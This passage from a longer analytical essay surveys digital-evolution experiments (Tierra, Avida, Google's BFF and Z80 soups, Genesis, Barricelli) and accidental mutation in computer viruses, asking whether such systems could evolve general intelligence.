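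Mutations occur mainly during copying. Tierra flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so about one in every 12 to 31 offspring of the ancestor has a copying error. It also flips a random bit somewhere in the soup for every 10,000 instructions executed, and instructions occasionally misfire, for example by adding two instead of one.

In Ray's system, programs that copied themselves faster or survived longer left more descendants. This was the only selection, because Ray gave the system no target or score.

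### Parasites and their successors

Programs in Tierra can't overwrite each other, but they can read and run each other's code. Parasites that exploit this appear within the first few million instructions of a typical run. If a mutation flips one particular bit in the ancestor's copying routine, the pattern marking the start of the routine becomes the one marking the end of the program. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces a 45-instruction offspring with no copying routine.

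On its own, this offspring cannot reproduce. But when it searches for a copying routine, the search extends into neighbouring programs. If there is a complete program within range, usually 200 to 400 instructions away, the parasite runs that program's routine and copies itself with it. Other kinds of program followed, which Ray identified by examining their code and growing them together:

| Program | Length | How it lives |
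|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself unaided |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Immune host | 79 | Copies itself; the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Survives alongside the immune host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Takes over the processor of any parasite that runs its code, and makes the parasite copy the hyper-parasite |
| Social program | 61 | Reproduces only when similar programs are next to it |
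| Cheater | 27 | Sits between social programs and captures the processor as control passes between them |

The populations also behaved like natural ones. When parasites became common, hosts became scarce, so parasites failed to reproduce and the hosts recovered. Parasites could also preserve variety. In one test, Ray switched off mutation and started with hosts of 20 different lengths. After 30 million instructions, only eight lengths remained. When he repeated the test with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 lengths, including the parasite's, remained after 35 million.

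In Tierra, one hand-written program gave rise to an evolutionary arms race on a computer much weaker than a modern phone. This is good evidence that natural selection works in software. But the programs were good only at getting copied, and the skills they evolved were ways to exploit other programs' copying or to prevent such exploitation. Programs in Tierra had no other problems to solve, so it did not meet the condition that selection must reward general cognition.

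### Why the programs got shorter

When every program gets the same amount of processor time, a short program has an advantage because it has fewer instructions to copy. Ray (1995), in *Evolutionary Optimization*, reports that the 80-instruction ancestor evolved into a program of 22 instructions, which needed 146 processor cycles per copy instead of 839. In Ray's *Complex Structures* (1995), which used a slightly different instruction set, an 82-instruction ancestor shrank to as few as 23 instructions within 400 generations. Other runs from the same ancestor stopped at 24, 26, 35 and 43 instructions, and running them longer produced no significant further evolution.

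Some of the longer programs had evolved a trick human programmers call unrolling the loop. To copy itself, the ancestor repeats a loop that moves one instruction, counts down, checks whether it has finished, and jumps back to the start. A program that moves two or three instructions before each jump needs fewer checks and jumps to copy itself. The 43-instruction program used 3.33 processor cycles per instruction copied, compared with 8.39 for its ancestor.

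Ray suggested that the longer programs had therefore found more intricate solutions and were not stuck on a poor design. However, his figures show that the 43-instruction program needed 143 cycles to reproduce, while a 24-instruction program from another run needed 95. With equal shares of processor time, the shorter program would outcompete the longer one. The run that ended at 43 instructions had found a clever copying loop but stopped well short of the best design available.

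This pressure works against intelligence. Memory and reasoning require extra instructions, which make a program slower to copy, so they are a disadvantage unless they help it reproduce. Ray could remove the penalty by giving each program processor time in proportion to its length. Under that rule, programs stayed around 80 instructions long for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million. In one run that favoured large programs, they grew to more than 23,000 instructions.

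Longer programs are not necessarily more complex, because the additional instructions may do nothing. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, tested this by counting how many different programs behave in the same way. In simplified form, his measure is

complexity = L − log₃₂(W),

where L is the program's length and W is the number of programs of that length with the same behaviour. Suppose 20 of a program's 80 instructions could be anything at all without affecting what it does. Then W is 32^20, and the program's complexity is 80 − 20 = 60 instructions.

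Standish applied the measure to a Tierra run of six billion instructions in which length carried no penalty. He sorted the programs into 26 types by how they behaved in contests with each other. The programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but their complexity did not increase. The ancestor scored 70, and none of the other types scored higher. One program that appeared after 3.3 billion instructions was 397 instructions long and scored only 34. Standish cautioned that the run was not especially long, and that useful complexity might take much longer to build up in the idle parts of the code.

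### Avida rewards logic

Avida resembles Tierra, but each program normally has a protected block of memory and cannot run its neighbours' code, so parasites like Tierra's cannot arise. The larger difference is that experimenters can reward programs for computing something. A program that reads in numbers and outputs the right answer to a logic problem gets extra processor time, so it reproduces faster. This lets experimenters test whether selection can build a complex ability that is not itself a way of copying.

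The best-known test is in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (*Nature*, 2003). The hardest problem they set was EQU, short for "equals", in which a program compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. With four bits, the inputs 1100 and 1010 give 1001. Avida's language has 26 instructions, and only one, nand, is a logic operation. A program needs at least five nand operations to compute EQU, plus other instructions to move the right numbers into place.

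Lenski and colleagues also rewarded eight simpler logic functions. The two easiest doubled a program's speed, harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. A program was rewarded only once for each function, but the rewards multiplied together, so one that performed all nine would run about 33 million times faster than one of the same length that performed none.

Each of the 50 populations began with 3,600 identical programs that could copy themselves but could not perform any logic function. Each program was 50 instructions long, and 35 of those were filler. Copying errors produced an average of 0.225 mutations per offspring, and each run lasted about 16,000 generations at the original program's copying speed.

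EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. The paths to it ranged from 51 to 721 steps, where each step is an offspring that differed from its parent. In the population the team studied most closely, EQU appeared at step 111, in a program of 60 instructions. Replacing any one of 35 of those instructions with a blank destroyed the program's ability to perform EQU. Most of the 35 had arisen earlier in the program's ancestry, and 22 of them were also necessary for simpler functions.

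Not every step was an improvement. Just before EQU appeared in that population, a mutation knocked out one of the simple functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program lost the ability, so EQU had depended on a mutation that was harmful when it occurred.

In the main control, Lenski and colleagues ran another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None evolved it, even though they tested more distinct programs, about 21 million per population compared with 12 million. The researchers calculated that 16 particular mutations would have been enough to turn the ancestor into a program that performed EQU. If that were the only solution, and each mutation had to produce one particular instruction out of 26, a random guess would succeed about once in 4 × 10^22 attempts. Many different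 programs can perform EQU, so the true odds were better, but 21 million attempts per population were still not enough.

Removing one or two of the simpler rewards made much less difference. EQU needed intermediate steps to evolve, but no particular step was essential. The team tested all 36 possible removals with ten populations each, and EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions that could serve as parts of EQU. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, since complex features evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. The reply is a convincing defence of Darwin but does not help much with strong AI, because the experimenters chose nine functions that build on one another and set higher rewards for the harder ones. For general intelligence to emerge unintentionally,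 an environment would have to happen to reward a similar series of steps all the way up to it. To evolve general intelligence deliberately, somebody would have to design such an environment.

### Memory and navigation

Programs in Avida have also evolved simple behaviour. In some experiments, predators evolved from prey and became better at finding and attacking other programs, while the prey became better at avoiding predators. In 2010 Laura Grabowski and colleagues at Michigan State University rewarded programs for following a winding trail across a grid. Signs along the trail showed which way to turn. In one version, some signs meant only "turn the same way as last time", so programs had to remember their previous turn, and some evolved to do so.

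This is memory, and it evolved because it was useful, but it holds only one bit, left or right. The experimenters chose the signs and their meanings, and a program that had evolved to follow them could not learn a new set during its lifetime, so it is very far from general intelligence. The human genome holds about six billion bits of genetic information, while Ray noted in *Evolution of Complexity*, an essay from about 2000, that digital organisms had never contained more than several thousand.

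### Levelling off, and how to measure it

Standish writes that Tierra and Avida produce a rich diversity of organisms at first, "yet ultimately peter out". Ray originally described Tierra's evolution as open-ended, but he later wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* that after a long productive period Tierra inevitably enters "permanent evolutionary stasis". He added that the community as a whole might have become more complex before then, but individual programs generally had not.

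Researchers have no single agreed test for open-endedness, so they have tried several. A common one, evolutionary activity statistics, tracks components of a population, such as particular genes or whole genotypes. A component accumulates activity for as long as it persists. Researchers compare this activity with that in a version of the system where survival is random, because a component that lasts much longer than it would by chance is probably useful. The method sorts systems into three classes: those with no adaptive activity, those with bounded adaptive activity, and those in which new useful components keep arriving without limit.

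In 1997 Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues used these statistics to compare the fossil record with Evita, a system like Tierra but without parasites. They found continuing growth in activity in the fossil record but not in Evita, and concluded that Tierra-like systems are not open-ended in the way life on Earth is. Alastair Channon reported in 2001 that his artificial-life world Geb had passed the test. But the greatest individual complexity in Geb grew only with the logarithm of the world's size, so a system can pass the test without coming any closer to a mind in practice.

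The statistics have other weaknesses. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) points out that some of the metrics make sense only in Avida, and that classifying a system as open-ended doesn't explain how it became so. *TerraLingua* (2026), which describes a simulated world of language-model agents, raises a more basic problem. Most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to decide in advance what to count, but an open-ended system should produce things they didn't anticipate.

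A formal test by Adams and colleagues avoids that decision by looking for repetition. An isolated deterministic system with a finite number of states must eventually repeat itself. The test classes evolution as unbounded if part of a larger system runs without repeating for longer than an isolated system of the same kind could. Even a single 80-instruction Tierran program has 2^400 possible states, or about 10^120, so no experiment could run long enough to observe a pass. *PEPA* (2026), a paper about an autonomous robot, argues that an agent would meet the criterion if it kept setting itself new goals forever and never repeated its behaviour. It would, but no finite experiment can show that the goals will never run out. The criterion also doesn't require the goals to become more sophisticated, and even a program with unlimited memory that only counts upward never repeats itself.

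Sharma (2026) used a stricter standard in *Genesis*, a system in which programs must stay within simulated physical limits and are not scored on performance. For example, the energy a program needs rises steeply with the length of its genome. Sharma counts evolution as sustained if at least a tenth of the changes to the genome typically last for more than 500 generations, and as open-ended if the complexity of what the programs do also keeps rising.

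Evolution was sustained in 7 of 12 runs of 10,000 generations each. In all seven, complexity levelled off at about the same value, and Sharma reports that no experiment with the system has yet met the standard for open-ended evolution. Two mechanisms helped sustain evolution in Genesis. One relaxed the limits when too many programs were failing, and the other brought back stored genomes when the population became too uniform. Without either one, more than 90% of runs failed. This short paper by one author covers only one system, so it cannot settle the question for the whole field, but its results match the pattern Ray and Standish found a quarter of a century earlier.

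### Why do they level off?

One possible explanation is a lack of computation. Standish's Tierra run executed six billion instructions, while Cotra's estimate for evolution on Earth was 10^41 operations. The units are not equivalent, but with a gap of about 31 orders of magnitude, small experiments could miss a great deal. A plateau can also be temporary, so stopping a run early could make it look permanent. Some of Ray's populations changed very little for more than a billion instructions and then suddenly moved to programs five to ten times as long.

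Ray himself wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* that simply scaling up the original Tierra would certainly not end the stasis. "Certainly" is too strong for something nobody had tried at a large scale, but the evidence partly supports him. The shrinking programs in Tierra gained nothing significant from longer runs, and Geb gained only slowly from a larger world.

A simple environment is a more direct explanation for the leveling off. Tierra gives programs uniform memory and evenly distributed processor time, so once they have found efficient ways to copy themselves and exploit each other, there may be little left to discover. Avida supports this explanation, since according to Standish, its programs became more complex over time when Adami's group set them a range of problems to solve. But adding problems only raises the limit, because a program that performs all nine functions in the EQU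 experiment has no further logic reward to gain.

Ray tried to find a richer environment in real computers. From the mid-1990s he worked at a research laboratory in Japan on Network Tierra, which ran in the background on many connected machines and paused on each while its owner was using it. The available processor time therefore varied by machine and by hour, and a program that could find idle machines would have an advantage. Ray also wanted to imitate the evolution of animals from single cells. He began with a program that ran as ten parallel "cells", two for reproduction and eight for sensing. Each sensing cell gathered information about a different machine, and together the eight determined where to send the offspring.

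Ray and Hart (1999), in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, report that the programs evolved various ways to search the network for processor time. In one lineage, the sensing cells divided their work between two groups, which raised the number of cell types from two to three. Ray called this the first indication that the network could produce the kind of complexity he was looking for. Standish judged the results a mixed success, because the programs stayed multicellular under mutation but did not show the growth in complexity the project was meant to achieve. A varied environment with real resources was not enough to produce that growth, at least at that scale.

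Letting programs change their own surroundings did not make their behaviour more complex either. In a second experiment with Genesis, Sharma let programs release a simulated chemical that remained in the environment after they died. Ten runs worked this way. In ten control runs, releasing the chemical carried the same penalty but had no effect on the environment. After 50,000 generations, the programs' behaviour was equally complex in both groups. The chemical had built up as intended, but the programs had not evolved to respond to it.

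The remaining possibility is that these systems lack something essential that nature has and nobody has identified. Ray suggested that they lack the kind of major transition that turned single cells into animals. Sharma suggests that the simulated laws of physics may themselves have to evolve. Standish suggested instead that evolution may normally level off, and that Earth may look typical only because of the observation selection effect. He proposed running very large numbers of different worlds and searching them automatically for the few in which complexity keeps growing.

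These explanations affect the sceptic's claim differently. If computation is the obstacle, the third of the five conditions, complexity that keeps growing, depends on the fifth, and better hardware will gradually test it. If the environment is the obstacle, people could try to design a better one, but an accidental process would have to find one ready-made. If a principle is missing, more runs of the existing systems would not help either deliberate design or an accidental process. Ray wrote that digital evolution would be a spectacular success if its potential came within several orders of magnitude of biological evolution's, and would lose its appeal if it fell ten orders short. He saw no evidence then favouring either outcome. The plateaus since then favour the pessimistic one, although all of them come from very small worlds.

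## Self-copying programs that arise from random code

Tierra and Avida both start from a hand-written self-replicator, so they skip the origin of life, which may have been a hard step in Earth's history. If a first self-copying program were extremely unlikely to arise by chance, unintended emergence could not begin unless someone wrote one. Since late 2023, researchers at Google have tested how hard this step is when every program starts as random bytes.

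### A soup with no goal

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated "soup" of 2^17 (131,072) programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programs are written in BFF, an extension of a minimal programming language called Brainfuck. BFF has ten instructions. Four move two pointers, called heads, left or right along the string. Two increase or decrease a byte by one, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and two mark the start and end of a loop. The other 246 byte values do nothing, so a random program contains two or three working instructions on average.

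In each round, or epoch, the computer does the following:

1. It picks programs in random pairs and joins each pair end to end, making a string of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the joined string from the first byte, for at most 8,192 steps.
3. It cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup, including any changes.

Instructions and data share the same string, so a running program can rewrite both itself and its partner. There is no fitness function. Most runs also include a little random mutation.

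One replicator that arose this way relies on a short loop. Both heads start at the first byte of the joined string, and the string wraps around, so moving left from the first byte leads to the last. Each pass through the loop has four steps:

1. The write head moves one place left. On the first pass, this takes it to the last byte of the partner.
2. The program copies the byte under the read head, at first its own opening byte, to the write head's position.
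3. The read head moves one place right.
4. If the byte now under the read head is not zero, the loop repeats.

After 64 passes, the program has replaced its whole partner with a reversed copy of itself. The copy works because the program is a palindrome, meaning its instructions are the same read forwards or backwards.

### How the team detected a takeover

Inspecting 131,072 programs by eye is impractical, so the team measured how well the soup compressed. Their measure, "high-order entropy", is roughly

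H − C/n,

where H is the information per byte if each byte is considered separately, C is the size of the soup in bits after compression, and n is the number of bytes. Random bytes score about zero, because a compressor can find no patterns in them. A soup full of copies of one program scores much higher, because the compressor can store the program once and refer back to it.

As a second check, the team gave each of the soup's 8 million starting bytes a unique label that travelled with it whenever a program copied it. The number of different labels fell gradually to about 3 million when no replicator took over, but dropped suddenly when one did, and a few labels came to dominate. The labels also let the team trace a replicator back to its origin. In one run, the first replicator appeared at epoch 2,355, but it could not tolerate the zeros that then spread through the soup, and a different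 family of replicators eventually took over.

Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. When the team stopped runs after 128 epochs, replicators had taken over in only 3 in 1,000, so most of the successful programs were not present at the start. Mutation wasn't necessary, since replicators also took over in about half of the runs with no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and each other.

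This conclusion had a weakness, because a replicator can appear and die out unnoticed, without ever taking over. When the team put one hand-written replicator into a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs only 22% of the time. A new replicator has about an even chance of being the second program in its next pair, where its partner's code runs first and may destroy it.

### Languages where replicators do not appear

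Replicators also arose in other languages. One version of the language Forth has a replicator only one byte long, and replicators took over within 1,000 epochs in almost all runs with that version. In another Forth experiment, programs shared one continuous memory of 65,536 bytes. Replicators that could spread through all of it usually appeared after about 180 billion instructions, which took roughly a minute. Experiments with the instructions of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s, produced several generations of replicators, and later ones copied themselves by more robust methods.

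The exception was SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or less. SUBLEQ can in principle perform any computation, but the shortest replicator the team managed to write in it was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. When the team added a replicator to the soup by hand, its copies often took over quickly, but no replicator arose from random bytes, even after billions of executions.

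Length is probably a large part of the reason. A particular string of 25 bytes has one chance in 256^25, or about 10^60, of appearing at a given place in random data. Other replicators may exist, and some of the 25 bytes may be free to vary, but there would have to be an enormous number of working variants to make chance discovery likely. BFF also skips bytes that are not instructions, so a copying loop can work even when junk bytes separate its parts. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect length to be important but not the only factor, and they have no general theory of which languages allow replicators to arise.

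### The 2026 re-analysis

In July 2026, a Google team that included two of the original authors, Agüera y Arcas and Luca Versari, revised the account of how BFF finds replicators. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) used a direct test for replicators. The test places a program next to random bytes, runs the pair, takes the resulting copy, and repeats this five times. It compares the results from several independent chains of these runs. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 byte positions are sufficiently consistent across the chains.

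With this test, the team could measure when the first replicator appeared, whether or not it spread. They mainly used a version of BFF with a single copy instruction that moves the read head automatically. The interacting soup produced its first replicator after an average of 2.5 million interactions. Each interaction can change two programs, so this counts as 5 million programs tested.

The team then removed the interactions and generated programs at random. In one version, every program was entirely new. In the other, the computer changed about one byte in 100 at each step, close to the rate of change in the interacting soup. The table gives the average number of programs tested for each replicator found.

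| Source of the random bytes | Entirely new programs | Changing 1 byte in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All byte values equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| Frequencies with which the soup writes each byte | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Half instructions, half other bytes | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| As above, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 | 990,000 |

The value 64 helps because the two heads can then start exactly one program length apart, and the copy lands in the right place. With this adjustment, random sampling needed about 53 times fewer programs than the soup. (Knierim and colleagues give the factor as roughly 25, which seems to come from dividing by the number of interactions instead of programs.)

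Random sampling finds replicators faster than pairwise interaction once the mix of bytes is suitable, so interaction is not an unusually powerful way to search for them. But the comparison is less one-sided than the figure of 94,000 suggests, because a person who knew the language chose that mix. Without such help, random sampling was about six times slower than the soup, and changing one byte in 100 was 88 times slower. Interaction is therefore a moderately good way to search without any knowledge of the language, but a poor choice for someone who has that knowledge.

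The 2024 finding about takeover still stands. Replicators can't spread through a soup of isolated programs, however many mutation produces, because they multiply only by overwriting other programs. The 2024 runs without mutation also still show that interaction alone can produce replicators.

### Preventing pieces from combining

Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators need to be assembled from smaller pieces. They defined a "merger" as the copying of a run of at least two bytes that no program had previously copied together. Mergers can build on earlier mergers, so the history of a string forms a tree. The tree's depth is the number of layers of mergers, and its width is the number of different strings that contributed to it.

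The team set limits on depth and width. If an interaction would produce a merger above the limit, the computer cancelled the interaction and returned both programs unchanged. Replicators still appeared, and even a limit of two on either measure only delayed them somewhat. The strictest limit banned all copying, so programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one. Replicators took much longer to appear under that rule, but 40% of runs had one after 50 million epochs.

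The limits did stop replicators from taking over. Earlier work relied on takeovers to detect replicators, so it could easily have missed any that appeared but didn't spread. The failure to spread is also weak evidence that combining pieces matters, because the limits restrict copying, which is how replicators spread.

### One condition out of five

Self-copying, the first of the five conditions for blind evolution, takes little computation to achieve in a suitable language. Even uniform random mutation at half the rate in the table needed only 950 million programs per replicator, which one ordinary computer can easily handle. Sceptics therefore can't argue against artificial life on the grounds that self-copying is too hard to start.

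However, BFF has complex operations built in, as Fischbacher (2025) points out in *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution*. To repeat a loop, the system has to scan back through the program, counting opening and closing brackets until it finds the matching one. Fischbacher thinks a simple chemical machine could hardly do this. BFF also leaves out the energy source that a chemical version would need. The experiments are therefore poor evidence that life began easily on Earth.

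This objection matters less for software, since every computer's processor can execute loops. But an ordinary computer's operating system normally stops programs from writing over each other's memory, and nothing routinely joins unrelated programs together and runs them, as the researchers did. Random code on the internet also isn't written in a language that tolerates errors as well as theirs did.

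The original experiment provides little evidence about the other four conditions. BFF programs tolerate some mutation, but only because the designers made most byte values harmless. They can't grow beyond 64 bytes. High-order entropy rises when copies fill the soup, whether or not those copies can do anything else. Programs gain an advantage only by copying well or resisting damage, so better reasoning isn't rewarded. We can infer almost nothing about how much computation it would take to find a mind from how much it took to find a short copying loop.

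A second Google experiment, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, July 2026), addressed some of these gaps. It started with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each, divided among 32 grids, each assigned a different polynomial for its programs to calculate. In each epoch, a program that calculated its polynomial correctly for three test inputs had a 70–100% chance of interacting with another program, compared with 30% for a program that failed. Among the correct programs, those that took fewer steps had a higher chance. Calculating the polynomial did not copy the program, so a successful lineage also needed its own way to reproduce.

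Copying and problem-solving both evolved over a million epochs. The first replicators used all 32 bytes to copy themselves, and the number of solved problems fell as they spread. Later replicators used a built-in Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. They needed only a few bytes to copy themselves, which left room for arithmetic, and they survived mutations more often. When Cicala and colleagues removed that instruction and its close relatives, programs evolved a longer copying loop with a different instruction, but it took over reliably only when there was pressure to solve problems. So evolution can improve a program's tolerance of mutation, at least when the language allows better ways to copy.

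Programs solved the harder polynomials only when the grids were connected. Isolated populations, each working on one problem, solved at most 15 of the simplest ones, even with 32 times as many programs per problem. When 5% of pairings could cross between grids, programs that had solved easier problems spread to harder ones and adapted. As in Avida's EQU experiment, the researchers supplied the series of problems. An extended version with 64 grids reached sixth-degree polynomials, but the 32-byte limit still restricted what programs could do.

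### Does merging drive complexity?

In Antikythera's *Origins*, the first chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas draws a much larger conclusion from this work, that life is literally computation. He starts from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out around 1950 how a complex machine could reproduce. One part of the machine reads instructions from a tape and builds what they describe, another copies the tape, and the tape contains instructions for building both parts. Cells do the same, with DNA as the tape.

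He then argues that mutation and selection account for only half of evolution. Mutation adjusts existing designs, as when finches evolve different beaks, but the large increases in complexity come from symbiogenesis, in which separate replicators merge into a new one. The standard example is mitochondria, which supply cells with energy and descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells about two billion years ago. The Berkman Klein Center's *What Is Intelligence?*, an announcement of a talk about the book, extends the argument to intelligence, saying that computational entities living in symbiosis have to model each other and can compute in parallel once they merge.

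The idea of merging in software is much older than BFF. In 1953 the mathematician Nils Barricelli ran some of the first artificial-life experiments, on a computer in Princeton with about five kilobytes of memory. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues describe and replicate these experiments in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026). Barricelli's world was a row of 512 cells, each empty or holding a number. In each generation, a number copied itself as many cells away as its value, to the right if positive and to the left if negative. If the copy landed where another number had been, the other number determined where the first made a further copy. When two numbers landed in the same cell, a rule either produced a changed number or removed both.

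In Barricelli's experiments, numbers formed groups that could persist only if their members helped each other copy. He also observed parasites, self-repair, and the exchange of parts between groups. He thought that copying and mutation could not start an evolutionary process without such partnerships. In a later experiment, groups competing for the same space played a simple game called TacTix. The winner reproduced, and play improved over the generations. But worlds with one rule throughout did not produce open-ended evolution, and those whose rules varied by region stayed active for longer.

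Barricelli's results show that cooperating groups can form by themselves and compete as units. The BFF experiments are weaker evidence for merging than Agüera y Arcas first suggested. In his Nautilus essay *In the Beginning, There Was Computation* (2024), he wrote that short pieces of code which tend to produce more code join into a full replicator, and that this process is a far more important source of novelty than random mutation. In support, he cited runs that became complex without any mutation. The re-analysis, two years later, found that mutation alone also produces replicators, and that they appear even when the system blocks nearly all combination. Merging may occur in BFF, but a first replicator doesn't depend on it. Complexity Digest's summary of one of his talks, *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), contrasts artificial life that evolves by merging with the usual theory of random mutation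 and selection. Given the re-analysis, that contrast is too strong, at least for BFF.

He also claims that merging causes further growth after a takeover. BFF programs often fill up with several nested loops, far more than copying requires, and extra replicators sometimes arise inside a larger one and protect it against mutations. The re-analysis did not test whether merging is the cause. The polynomial experiment offers an indirect comparison, because in one version the computer copied programs exactly, so code could not mix and mutation was the only source of inherited change. Programs in this version solved more of the hard problems than programs that evolved their own copying. They had the advantage of using all 32 bytes for arithmetic, but they became more capable without merging. Cicala and colleagues did not study merging systematically, and most of the successful replicators they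 inspected reproduced without a genetic contribution from a partner.

None of this refutes the biological case, since the merger that produced mitochondria did happen. Knierim and colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas, still believe that life makes powerful use of recombination, but they no longer consider the interaction of BFF programs a good model of it. They describe finding a better model as an open problem.

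His broader claim that life arises wherever an environment supports computation, with some randomness and enough time, also needs qualifying. SUBLEQ supports any computation and allows replicators, but none has appeared there by chance. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) proves that an environment can even support any computation without being able to sustain replication beyond trivial copying. Its example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to the same local rule. Moving units perform the computation and mark each cell they leave. A unit halts if it enters a cell that another has marked, so no unit can pass on the information that another would need to become a copy. Cotler and colleagues designed this automaton to make their point, and most familiar examples that support universal computation also support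 replication.

These experiments did not test whether merging leads to intelligence, because no program had to model another. The behavior closest to modeling another program evolved in some of the polynomial runs. One of the processor's registers always held zero at the start of an interaction but usually held a nonzero number during a test. A few lineages evolved to check that register and stop early during tests, which saved steps and so improved their chance of reproducing.

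## Computer viruses: self-copying code released into the world

The replicators in the Google experiments stayed in the memory the researchers gave them, but computer viruses have spread between people's machines since the early 1980s with no experimenter in charge. If any existing software could evolve intelligence by accident, viruses would seem the obvious candidates.

Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to contain "a possibly evolved copy of itself". The computer scientist Jean-Yves Marion writes that security researchers seem to accept this as the founding definition, and that it allows a virus's offspring to be a mutation of the original. People often use "virus" for any malicious program, which SANS Internet Storm Center's *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)* calls incorrect. A worm, for example,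 spreads over networks without attaching itself to another program. Worms are as relevant here as viruses because both copy themselves.

When someone starts an infected program, the virus's code also runs and infects other programs. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) gives the typical length of a virus as 200 to 4,000 bytes. Part of the code spreads the virus, and most viruses also have a part that does something else, such as displaying a message or deleting files.

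### Changing appearance but not behaviour

Early antivirus programs recognised a virus by its signature, a sequence of bytes found in every copy. Virus writers responded with polymorphic viruses, which encrypt their code differently with each infection, and later with metamorphic viruses, which rewrite their code into different instructions that do the same job. A virus with a 16-bit encryption key could have 65,536 different appearances, but every copy would decrypt to the same program.

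*Darwin Inside the Machines* (2011), by Iliopoulos, Ször and Avida co-creator Chris Adami, calls this kind of change "cryptic variation" and contrasts it with functional variation, which changes what a program does. Cryptic variation cannot produce new abilities. It also gives no protection against a defender who recognises the virus by its behaviour, because all the copies behave alike.

A random disguise also isn't inherited. Suppose a scanner misses the copies encrypted with one key. Those copies survive, but their offspring get new random keys, so the advantage disappears after one generation. The virus's author decided beforehand what could vary and how, and the copies stay within those limits. For this reason, Spafford regards even the pattern of alterations as a human product.

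People also made the larger changes. Attackers created over 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007, and as far as Iliopoulos and colleagues knew, humans had engineered all of them. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, observed that viruses fit naturally into a family tree with clear lines of descent, but they too credited this evolution mainly to programmers.

### How many mutants would copying errors produce?

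A virus could also change without anyone's help if a computer copied it incorrectly. The expected number of mutants is roughly

N × L × u,

where N is the number of copies, L is the virus's length in bits, and u is the chance that a bit changes during copying without any error check catching it. To find how many mutants still run, multiply by the share of mutations that the code tolerates.

If a virus at the top of Spafford's range, with 4,000 bytes or 32,000 bits, makes a billion copies with one uncaught error per 10^12 bits, the expected number of mutants is 10^9 × 32,000 × 10^-12 = 32. This error rate is illustrative, since the true one depends on the equipment. Iliopoulos and colleagues say that ordinary machine code tolerates mutations only "on the order of fractions of a percent". At 0.5%, the expected number of working mutants is 0.16, or about one per six billion copies. The table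 shows how strongly this result depends on the error rate.

| Uncaught errors | Mutants per billion copies | Mutants that still run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^15 bits | 0.032 | 0.00016 |
| 1 in 10^12 bits | 32 | 0.16 |
| 1 in 10^9 bits | 32,000 | 160 |

A billion copies is a high estimate for a single virus. Melissa, which spread by email in 1999, was reported on over 80,000 computers in under two weeks, according to *Real artificial life* (Ackley, 2000). At the middle error rate, it would take about 78,000 outbreaks of that size to produce one working mutant. In the Avida experiment on the EQU function, the average offspring had 0.225 mutations, about seven million times as many as the average copy of this virus.

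Most mutants that still run are no better at spreading than their parent. A higher error rate wouldn't help much, because most of the extra mutants would be broken. If every copy had one error and 0.5% of copies worked, a virus would need to make 200 copies on average to replace itself. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that evolution works best when 10–40% of mutations are harmless, a range that includes the proteins of living things but is far above what machine code allows.

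### Accidents that produced new viruses

This calculation covers only random bit errors. Real viruses have changed by accident more often than it suggests, mainly because other software mishandled them.

Most documented cases of accidental mutation involve macro viruses, which infect macros, the small programs people store in documents to automate tasks. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe an error in Microsoft Word that randomly corrupted these viruses and created thousands of variants. Many could still spread because Word often skipped the damaged instructions. Word's macro language therefore tolerated mutation much better than machine code does, though nobody had designed it to. Corruption also produced a variant of CIH, a machine-code virus. The damage affected a non-essential part, so the variant still copied itself, and most scanners missed it.

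Microsoft Office 97 automatically converted old macros to a new language and sometimes converted the viruses among them. *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion* calls the converted viruses "natural upconverts". The paper also describes a problem for antivirus companies. The obvious way to prepare for these viruses was to convert every old virus in their collections, but this would have meant creating new viruses, which they considered unethical.

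Macro viruses can also combine. Muttik (1999), in *Macro Viruses*, explains that Word copied macros by name, so if two viruses on the same computer had macros with the same name, one might end up with the other's version. Some of these hybrids replicated successfully. Others picked up macros from legitimate software, including one that Microsoft had released to fight an early macro virus. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015), which reprints Muttik's article, also describes "devolved" variants, some of which could no longer replicate. Spafford mentions two strains of a Macintosh virus that combined when they came into contact, but the resulting hybrids usually could not replicate.

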